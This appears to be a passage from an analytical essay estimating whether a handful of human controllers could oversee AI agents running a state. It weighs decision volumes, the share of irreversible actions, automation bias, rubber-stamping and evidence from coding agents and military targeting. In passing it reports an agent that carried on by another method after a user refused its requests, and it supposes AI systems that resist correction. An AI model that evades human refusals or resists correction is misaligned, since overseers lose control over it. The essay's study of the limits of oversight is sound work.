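The army's 10,000 orders a day, used as an illustration earlier, are realistic. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts, fuel and food for the US military, has reported about 10,000 contract actions a day and close to 100,000 requests for supplies.

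The table deliberately leaves out payments. The US Treasury makes more than a billion a year, but nearly all of them carry out an earlier decision, such as granting a pension. Across the whole economy, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted 204.5 billion payments by card, bank transfer and cheque in 2021, or 560 million a day. If AI systems ran the shops, factories and banks as well as the ministries, they would handle most of those payments and make the choices of price, stock and supplier that led to them.

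The official figures also reflect how much human officials have time to examine. In fiscal year 2024 the tax agency completed about 505,000 audits, roughly one for every 500 returns and forms it processed. An AI tax office could examine every return as closely as today's auditors examine a few, and each examination would require a decision that nobody makes now, whether to accept the return, query it or penalise the taxpayer. Examining all the suspicious transactions, most of which never lead to an investigation, would likewise create more decisions. AI could also remove some decisions, since a tax office that already knew everyone's income would not need most people to file.

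The supply of AI looks ample for this workload. The traffic through Google's interfaces alone would be enough to give each of the 4.6 million matters almost twice as much work as a tyre purchase. Even the low end of Epoch's range would allow seven agents to work around the clock on every matter that arrived that day. With 20% of that computing, each matter would still have more than one agent. So a shortage of computing probably would not limit the number of decisions in an AI-run state. The number would depend much more on how finely the systems divided up the work.

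### Twelve million products

Soviet planners faced the problem of dividing up the work when they tried to run a whole industrial economy from the centre. Their main tool was the *material balance*. For steel, the planners at Gosplan, the state planning committee, listed where the year's supply would come from (new output, stocks and imports) and who had asked for it. Requests usually exceeded supply, so the planners cut some requests or ordered more output. But making more steel took more coal and ore, so they had to change those balances too, which upset others. They rarely had time to follow the effects very far before the year began.

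The economist Alec Nove, in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of shoe. Gosplan drew up balances for only about 2,000 broad groups. The state supply agency and the ministries handled tens of thousands of narrower groups, and only a few hundred of the most important went to the government's top body for approval. If Gosplan's 2,000 balances had included every product, each would have covered an average of 6,000. The Politburo under Stalin worked at a still coarser level, handling roughly 3,000 matters a year on every subject.

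Planners kept the work manageable by lumping products together, but they lost detail that mattered. A factory with a target in tonnes could meet it by making its products heavier than anyone wanted. Nove repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully balanced and detailed plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Viktor Glushkov, a pioneer of Soviet computing, warned in the 1960s that without better technology the whole adult population would have to work in planning and administration.

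AI agents could be the workforce Glushkov said the country would need. The low end of Epoch's range is almost three agents for each of Nove's 12 million products. AI planners could give every type of ball bearing its own balance and follow each change through the economy until the figures agreed. The number of balances would rise from thousands to 12 million a year, or about 33,000 a day, even if the planners settled each one only once. The plan would be much better, but controllers who looked at only a few hundred balances, as the Soviet leadership did, would see a far smaller share of the planning.

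The controllers could avoid central planning by letting AI-run firms buy and sell in markets. Nobody would then have to balance steel against coal for the whole country. The firms' AI systems would still make production decisions, but few of these would reach the controllers.

### One rule, millions of cases

The number of matters is a better estimate of the number of decisions than the number of tokens is, but it is still too high, because most official matters are applications of a rule. Every January, Social Security payments rise with inflation. The increase for 2026 was 2.8%, and it changed the payments of about 75 million people. No official considered any of them individually, and nobody chose the percentage. The agency applies a formula that Congress wrote into law in 1972, so one decision still determines tens of millions of payments a year.

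A rule can also immediately change how millions of cases are treated. Until August 2025, parcels worth up to $800 could enter the United States without duty, and about 4 million arrived each day. President Trump ended the exemption for all countries with one order. Someone counting customs actions would find millions of changes where someone counting presidential decisions would find one.

Computers already apply most of the rules. Software pays or rejects the great majority of Medicare claims, and people check the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims. A modern state therefore runs much of its routine business with very little human review, so by this measure AI would change less than the totals suggest.

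Other rules leave most decisions to whoever applies them. To receive Social Security disability benefits, a person must have a condition that prevents substantial work and will last at least a year or end in death. Examiners apply that definition to about 2 million new claims a year. For each claim, an examiner has to read the medical evidence, decide whom to believe and judge what work, if any, the person could still do. This involves at least one real decision, on which two careful examiners can disagree. By writing the definition, controllers would settle the easy claims in advance but leave the hard ones to their AI systems.

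The number of decisions a state makes depends partly on who counts them. A controller who counts rules may reasonably say that she decides nearly everything, while a claimant whose case fell in a rule's grey area would say that a machine decided the case.

### Routine, consequential and irreversible matters

For oversight, it helps to sort matters by how serious a mistake would be and how hard it would be to correct. A *routine* matter follows a clear rule, and mistakes are easy to correct. A *consequential* matter seriously affects a person or commits a lot of money, usually calls for judgement, and is hard to correct. An *irreversible* matter is one in which a mistake can't be corrected.

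| Kind | Examples | Rough number per day in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | paying an ordinary medical claim, accepting a tax return, clearing a parcel | over 4 million |
| Consequential | refusing a disability claim, auditing a business, making an arrest | tens of thousands |
| Irreversible | giving a donated organ to one patient instead of another, firing a weapon at a person | perhaps a few hundred in peacetime |

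The middle figure is the sum of four kinds of case with official counts. Each day there are about 19,000 arrests, 5,500 first decisions on disability claims, 1,900 immigration court decisions and 1,400 tax audits. The total is nearly 28,000, or about 0.6% of the 4.6 million matters. It leaves out large contracts and all business decisions, so the true number is higher.

The last figure is a guess, since no agency counts irreversible decisions as such. American hospitals carried out about 48,000 organ transplants in 2024, or 130 a day, and American police shoot and kill about three people a day. War would push the number up quickly. The American bombing of North Vietnam under President Johnson averaged more than 200 attack sorties a day, and each could bomb several places.

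Organ transplants show that an irreversible choice can also follow a rule. When a kidney becomes available, a national computer system ranks waiting patients by factors such as medical match, waiting time and distance. Doctors can turn down an offer, but the ranking largely determines who gets one. A president would add nothing by reviewing cases one at a time. The formula deserves close attention, though, because a flaw in it would keep sending organs to the wrong patients.

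Small errors in routine matters can also add up to a large one. The US government estimated that 7.66% of the money paid through traditional Medicare in fiscal year 2024, or $31.7 billion, did not meet the program's rules, mostly because paperwork was missing or inadequate. That total is larger than NASA's annual budget, but hardly any of the claims would have been worth a minute of a ruler's time, and a controller who sorted cases by size would never look at them.

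An AI-run state would also face important decisions about the AI systems themselves, which today's statistics don't cover. Somebody would have to decide when to replace a model, what to train its successor on and which systems may control weapons. There might be only a few such decisions a week, but some could be irreversible if the new system resisted correction. They could also look routine. For example, outsiders could have taken the secret retraining in Kastner's story for ordinary engineering work.

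Delay can make a reversible mistake permanent. An applicant who loses a disability claim can appeal, and many win. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that almost 110,000 people had died between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeals. Controllers who decided such appeals themselves would make the wait much longer.

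## How large is the shortfall, and is it growing?

Five controllers could not read about every routine payment, and they would have little reason to. They could save their time for actions that nobody can undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends that people supervising AI agents look hardest at consequential changes that are difficult to reverse. But there would still be far too many irreversible actions for five people to review.

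### The central estimate

The share of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible.

| Quantity | Central case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
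| Reviews per day | 600 | Five controllers, ten hours each, five minutes per item |
| Agents running | 33 million | Assumption: the low end of Li and Bye's range for the world's new chips |
| Actions per agent | 1 an hour | Assumption: a guess with no data behind it |
| Actions per day | 792 million | 33 million × 24 |
| Irreversible share | 0.8% | Assumption: the same as among Anthropic's customers |
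| Irreversible actions per day | 6.3 million | 792 million × 0.008 |
| Coverage of irreversible actions | 1 in 10,600 | 600 ÷ 6.3 million |

In the central case, each agent does something irreversible about once every five days. The controllers could keep up only if each agent did so no more than once every 150 years.

### Which assumption matters most

Doubling the number of agents has the same effect on coverage as doubling the time per review. But some of the assumptions could be wrong by much more than others. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time with the rest held fixed.

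| Assumption | Range | Coverage of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 20 seconds to 2 hours | 1 in 700 to 1 in 250,000 |
| Number of agents | 1 million to 171 million | 1 in 320 to 1 in 55,000 |
| Actions per agent | one a day to one a minute | 1 in 440 to 1 in 630,000 |
| Irreversible share | 0.01% to 1.6% | 1 in 130 to 1 in 21,000 |

The number of actions per agent is the figure that affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. One an hour is probably too low to use with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of all tool calls, including those that only look something up. A busy agent makes many calls in an hour. At one call a minute, an agent would do something irreversible about every two hours. That is believable for an agent that answers customers' emails, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

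Anthropic's category of irreversible actions includes sending an email, which is usually harmless, so it is much wider than serious irreversible matters such as organ transplants. The United States faces perhaps a few hundred of these serious matters a day. If there were 300, the controllers could give each one five minutes and finish in half a day. If they gave each one two hours, they could review 25, or one in 12. They could give a five-minute review to about one in 47 of the roughly 28,000 consequential matters, such as arrests and disability claims.

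The shortfall disappears if the definition is strict enough. But in this scenario, the AI systems would first have to find those 300 matters among the 792 million actions. The strict count also leaves out business decisions and changes to the AI systems themselves.

### A share measured mostly on software

Software made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, back-office work made up another 9.1% and finance 4.0%. Programmers can reverse most mistakes because they keep old versions of their code and can test a change before releasing it, but a state cannot fully undo a wrongful deportation.

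If none of the software calls were irreversible, 1.6% of the remaining calls would be irreversible, and coverage would fall by half, to 1 in 21,000. So the large amount of software in the sample can't by itself have distorted the result very much. The other half of the sample matters more, because it was mostly ordinary office work, such as marketing and sales, and included few of the things that only governments do.

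The way Anthropic counted also affects the figure. An agent that edits the same file 200 times adds 200 calls to the total, while one that signs a single contract adds one, so long programming jobs lower the irreversible share. Claude judged each call separately, so it would have missed an agent that bankrupted a supplier through 30 steps that were each easy to undo. On the other hand, some of the most dangerous-looking calls were probably security tests with no real effects. The share for a state could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

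Some reversible actions are worth checking too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If the controllers had to review 29.6% of the 792 million actions, they could check about one in 390,000 of those.

The estimate of 600 reviews a day may also be too high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at outputs. A controller with five minutes per review can look at little else. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that sending the reviewer more routine cases can leave too little attention for the dangerous one. This result comes from the model, not from tests on people.

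### Counting words instead

At full speed, the five controllers could read 714,000 words a day. About 34 trillion words a day pass through Google's model interfaces, so the controllers could read about one word in 48 million.

This makes the shortfall look worse than it is. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that such totals mostly measure computing effort, and agents spend much of that effort rereading. If all the traffic were like the army's tyre purchase, only 4% of it would be new text, and the controllers would read one new word in 1.9 million. If they read only the two-page memos, they would read one word in 12,000. That is close to the central estimate by coincidence, since the two calculations share almost no figures.

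### A ministry of reviewers

One person can review 120 items in a ten-hour day, so reviewing each day's 6.3 million irreversible actions would take about 53,000 people working every day of the year. With a 40-hour week, it would take 92,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of 16 million.

This is a small number of people for a large country, fewer than one in a thousand of America's 100 million knowledge workers. If the nearly 3 million employees of the US government shared the work, each would have about two reviews a day, which would take ten minutes in total. Even with 171 million agents, 480,000 full-time reviewers would be enough. The shortfall therefore comes from concentrating authority in five people as well as from the speed of AI. But if each review took two hours, the central case would need 2.2 million reviewers.

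The controllers could afford to pay 92,000 reviewers, but they would then depend on other people's cooperation again. A reviewer could refuse to approve an action, demand something in return for approving it, or tell a journalist about it. Together, the reviewers would see every irreversible action the state took, including whatever the controllers most wanted to hide.

The controllers could show each reviewer only a fragment of a plan. A reviewer who sees only an order for 40 buses can't tell that they will carry prisoners, but she also can't tell that the prison is already full, so she is less able to catch mistakes.

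A staff of this size would also need about 10,000 managers, in four layers between the reviewers and the controllers, if each manager supervised ten people. People would then have examined every irreversible action, but the controllers themselves would still have examined only 1 in 10,600. They would have to trust the ministry for the rest, much as earlier rulers trusted their officials.

The Stasi shows how far such trust can fail. It had screened its staff for loyalty for decades, yet when citizens began occupying its district offices in December 1989, the officers inside did not shoot. Controllers who feared a similar failure would have a strong reason to leave the 92,000 posts empty and accept the shortfall.

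### How fast the volume is growing

The controllers' 3,000 minutes a day will not increase, but the volume of AI work is rising quickly. Traffic through Google's model interfaces grew by roughly 40% to 60% in each quarter of the past year. It passed 10 billion tokens a minute according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and 16 billion according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

The supply of computing is growing at a similar pace. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17 times in two years. The new chips are unlikely to stand idle, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, as Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

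If irreversible actions grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as Li's measure of the capacity to run agents, coverage would fall from 1 in 10,600 to 1 in 49,000 after one year and 1 in 220,000 after two. To keep coverage from falling, the number of controllers would have to rise from five to 23 after one year and about 10,000 after five years.

Activity might grow faster than the number of agents, because agents create work for one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activity compounds as agents are added. Agents already produce a great deal of software, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team can't review more code just because its agents can write more.

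But more computing doesn't necessarily mean more irreversible actions, because agents might use it to think longer about each decision. The supply of chips doesn't affect how many kidneys are donated or how many people apply for a disability pension. While AI is still taking over work from people, the number of irreversible actions it takes will probably rise fast. In a country where AI already did nearly everything, that growth could slow even if the agents kept producing more text every year.

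### A model of the widening gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic model in which the gap keeps widening. It compares what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs to have a person verify the result. In simplified form, the two costs are:

cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost of verifying = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

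A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a human's wage, and verifies the result when that costs less than its budget for checking. A longer wait for the outcome makes verification more expensive, because somebody has to answer for a possible mistake until the outcome is known. By this formula, an order for winter tyres costs more to verify in spring than in autumn because the wait is longer.

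The main result follows from the fact that computing power appears only in the first formula. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, of which AI can cheaply do 40 and people can afford to verify 50. In the model, doubling computing power raises the number AI can cheaply do to 80, and doubling it again raises it to all 100. The number people can afford to verify stays at 50, so half of the economy's tasks then run without an affordable check.

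Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two numbers the *measurability gap*. In this example, it grows from minus 10 to plus 50. A negative gap doesn't guarantee safety, because some of the first 40 tasks may not be among the 50 that people can verify.

In the model, the second number can also fall. People gain the experience they need for checking by doing routine work, and they lose it without practice. As AI takes over that work, fewer people learn the job, so verifying becomes more expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*. They think simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience and better monitoring tools could reveal mistakes sooner.

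Another equation treats alignment as something that needs upkeep. Human oversight restores it, and it wears away faster as the measurability gap widens. It settles at:

alignment = oversight effort ÷ (oversight effort + sensitivity × gap)

In this equation, alignment runs from 0 to 1, and effort is a share of all human time. With a gap of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, an effort of 0.5 keeps alignment at 0.5, while an effort of 0.1 lets it fall to about 0.17. Five controllers in a country of millions would supply almost no effort, so alignment would fall almost to zero. But Catalini and colleagues assume the equation's form, and it may be wrong. An AI system that nobody checks might keep the goals it started with.

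The model is not estimated from data, and the numbers in the diagrams are only illustrations. It takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. The main result also follows almost directly from leaving computing power out of the cost of verifying.

There is good evidence that the cost of automating is falling. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

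The evidence on verification is much thinner. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the missing junior loop. They also cite Google surveys that link greater use of AI to less stable software. Neither finding measures how much effort verification takes. To test the model, researchers would have to record over several years how long competent people take to check the same kinds of AI work.

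MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary from the business school where Catalini works, says the time a person needs to check AI's work is "fixed by biology". That is a stronger claim than the one in the model. A person's day has a fixed length, but one check can take much less time when the work comes in a form that is easy to test, such as a mathematical proof. Most of a ruler's decisions don't come in that form.

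In the model, a firm that faces heavy penalties for mistakes spends more on checking. Controllers who refuse to hire anyone can't do this, because they have only their own 3,000 minutes. If they did hire the ministry of reviewers, they would run into the missing junior loop, since people learn to judge a tyre contract largely by buying tyres, which AI would now do. If experience faded by 10% a year and nobody renewed it, half of it would be gone in seven years. By the model's formula, the ministry would then need about 185,000 reviewers to do the work of 92,000.

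## Does human review still catch mistakes when the volume is high?

A ministry of 92,000 reviewers could look at every irreversible action, but a person can look at a bad order and still miss the problem. The estimates so far count an item as reviewed once somebody has spent the allotted time on it. They therefore count *rubber-stamping*, which means approving items without examining them well enough to notice a bad one, as review even though it catches very little. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers who supervise AI agents, because they approve large numbers of actions every day.

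### The approval experiment

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company replaced these requests with an automated checker and describes an experiment comparing the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one routine approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

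The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The checker, an AI model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker did equally well throughout.

The checker stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, or 5%. If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone. Controllers who meant to catch what AI reviewers miss would need to do far better than the testers did.

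Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that teams using the checker complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had no stake in the project. A developer who risked deleting her own company's database would probably read more carefully. But even if such developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

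The experiment has two other, less obvious weaknesses. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, and someone who refused everything would have stopped every dangerous one. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If careless testers clicked through more requests, they would be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

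In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, an AI model graded the sessions.

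In one experiment, giving people fewer requests to review clearly didn't make them much better at catching mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each request and blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another 44 people saw only ten requests that a model had picked out, including all seven of these, and blocked 53.9%. The gap between the groups is small enough to be chance.

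The actions counted as bad in Yan's study were more debatable than those in Anthropic's. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport without being asked, which many people would welcome. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

A controller who spent 20 seconds on each item would reach her fiftieth in 17 minutes. If she then did as badly as the testers, she would stop only 5% of dangerous items for the rest of her ten-hour day. Suppose one item in 1,000 is dangerous. At that speed, the five controllers could look at 9,000 items a day, nine of them dangerous, and would stop about one dangerous item every two days. If they spent five minutes on each item, they could review 600 a day and would have to recognise three-quarters of the dangerous ones to stop as many.

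So skimming many items could catch as much as reading a few carefully, if the danger is visible at a glance. It was in Anthropic's experiment, but it would not be in the cancelled contract for winter tyres.

### Approving out of habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are safe and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they appear to read some of what it shows them. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake.

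Many people have reduced the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had included too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A controller who approves a "spring supply plan" from its title similarly authorises whatever the plan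 contains.

Approving an agent's requests doesn't necessarily mean that people trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work. Refusing doesn't always give them control. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit.

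Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the source of the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, gives more reason for hope. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people who stop approving every step may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

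The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Nobody knows how many mistakes Claude made in these sessions, so the interruption rate can't show what share people caught.

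Among business customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. Watching and interrupting agents also requires someone to watch them, and in the central estimate each controller would have 6.6 million agents.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when visible evidence shows it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, which were practice, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion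 was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Expertise helped the radiologists considerably, but the machine still influenced the experienced ones. The controllers would have to judge decisions about tyres, tax, kidneys and bridges, and would be beginners in most of these subjects. A brief that ends with a recommendation could sway them as much as the false suggestions swayed the least experienced radiologists.

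*Decision fatigue* means that people who have made many choices start to take the easier option. In *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined almost 22,000 visits to American doctors for coughs, colds and similar infections. Writing a prescription is often easier than explaining to a patient why she doesn't need one, and doctors had 26% higher odds of prescribing antibiotics in the fourth hour of a session than in the first.

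In 2025, David Andersson and colleagues found no evidence of decision fatigue in a large set of decisions by nurses on a Swedish health advice line. Fatigue may therefore depend on the type of work, or on whether there is an easy option to fall back on. Controllers would always have one, since approving an item takes a single click and refusing it means working out what to do instead.

Reviewers can also miss bad items because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Better AI would make this problem worse for the controllers, because they would be more likely to overlook each mistake as mistakes became rarer.

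Catalini and colleagues' model assumes that reviewers lose experience without practice, and a medical study offers some support. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Within a few months of the AI's introduction, the same doctors found such growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before it arrived. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

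*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects results like this with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. The paper adds that careless oversight could affect future models, because companies train them partly on people's responses.

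### How developers manage

Developers who supervise agents have found ways to cope with the volume. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the interviewers, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into checking the result afterwards.

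Few of the developers could check everything, so they used substitutes. Many read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others looked at test results instead of the code, or skimmed the agent's own summary of its changes. One asked two different agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed. When developers worked with unfamiliar tools, they often had little choice but to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He said he had looked at every line but was "not a judge of Go".

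Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as reasonable adaptations, not laziness. Each can still fail. An agent can depart from its plan, tests cover only what their author thought of, and two agents can make the same mistake. A summary is especially weak evidence because the agent under review wrote it.

Developers checked more when more was at stake. One let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would rely on. Another approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask him exactly how it worked. Repairs added to the work because an agent that fixed one fault might also change something else, so careful developers felt they had to read everything again.

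The developers interviewed were skilled, worked at well-funded companies, and mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the results easier to check. Someone supervising a year-long construction programme would have a harder time. The interviews also rely on developers' own accounts of what they do and don't measure how many mistakes their shortcuts let through.

### Twenty seconds for a target

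In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an air strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. One described his role as little more than a stamp of approval.

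The officers said the army adopted Lavender's list after checking several hundred names by hand and finding the system right about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the wrong man. At 20 seconds per name, the five controllers could have approved the whole list in just over four days.

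The Israeli army disputed this account. It told the *Guardian*, which published the officers' testimony at the same time, that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of the review could be partly right, because an army can require an independent examination and still leave its officers only 20 seconds for it. No public record shows how long the officers took.

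The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has also tried to speed up targeting, using software called Maven. In exercises, about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

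In 2026, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. A Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). His opinion is not evidence that AI selected the school or that an officer approved the target too quickly. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

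Mistakes are harder to discover in targeting than in programming. A developer who approves a bad change often finds out within days, when something breaks, but an officer who approves the wrong name may never find out, because the army may go on counting the dead man as a militant. Without that feedback, reviewers can't learn which mistakes they tend to miss, and their commanders can't tell whether a 20-second review is long enough.

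### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that doubled its output without doubling its reviewers and apparently wasn't swamped with mistakes, which is surprising given how much reviewers miss. In June 2025, the company's head of technology asked staff to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 before the target was set.

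Each reviewer's load doubled too, and the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

Other organisations show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for who had submitted them. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% in early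 2024 to below 30%.

The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. But reverts count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so the rate can stay low because the code is good or because fewer people are reading it. A steady rate also means more reverts in total as the number of changes grows. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes.

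Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall. He and colleagues have no records of what each fix was for, so they can't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or clearing up old problems. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But some faults take months to appear, and others only make the code harder to maintain.

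Even if quality did hold up, human review may not be the reason, since people were reviewing a smaller share of the work. Better models, good tests or the automated reviewers could explain it equally well. The study therefore supports delegating work to AI more than it supports relying on people to check it.

The controllers would also care about failures that reverts are unlikely to reveal. Users complain when software crashes, but a purchasing program that quietly favoured one supplier could otherwise work perfectly for years, and nobody would see a reason to undo it.

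## Can a few people govern by rules, samples and exceptions?

Large organisations have always relied on writing rules, checking a few cases at random and asking staff to refer anything unusual to their managers. The five controllers could spend their 3,000 minutes a day the same way. For example, if the payment software rejected any order that broke the bidding rules, it would be harder for a purchasing program to favour one supplier, and no controller would have to look at the orders. The controllers might also review more attentively than if they approved each action, since users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests.

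### A planner called Max

*Max* (Parson, 2020) is a thought experiment that takes government by rules about as far as it can go. An AI named Max runs all of an economy's production, while people still choose what they buy. Parson gives Max unlimited computing power to set aside the old question of whether anyone could do the calculations that planning requires.

In the first version, Max sets the quantities of supplies each firm will receive and of goods it must deliver, as Soviet planners did, but without their arithmetic errors. Parson rejects this version because managers would still have information that Max lacked. They could cut quality, divert supplies or mistreat their workers, and more detailed orders would not fully prevent this.

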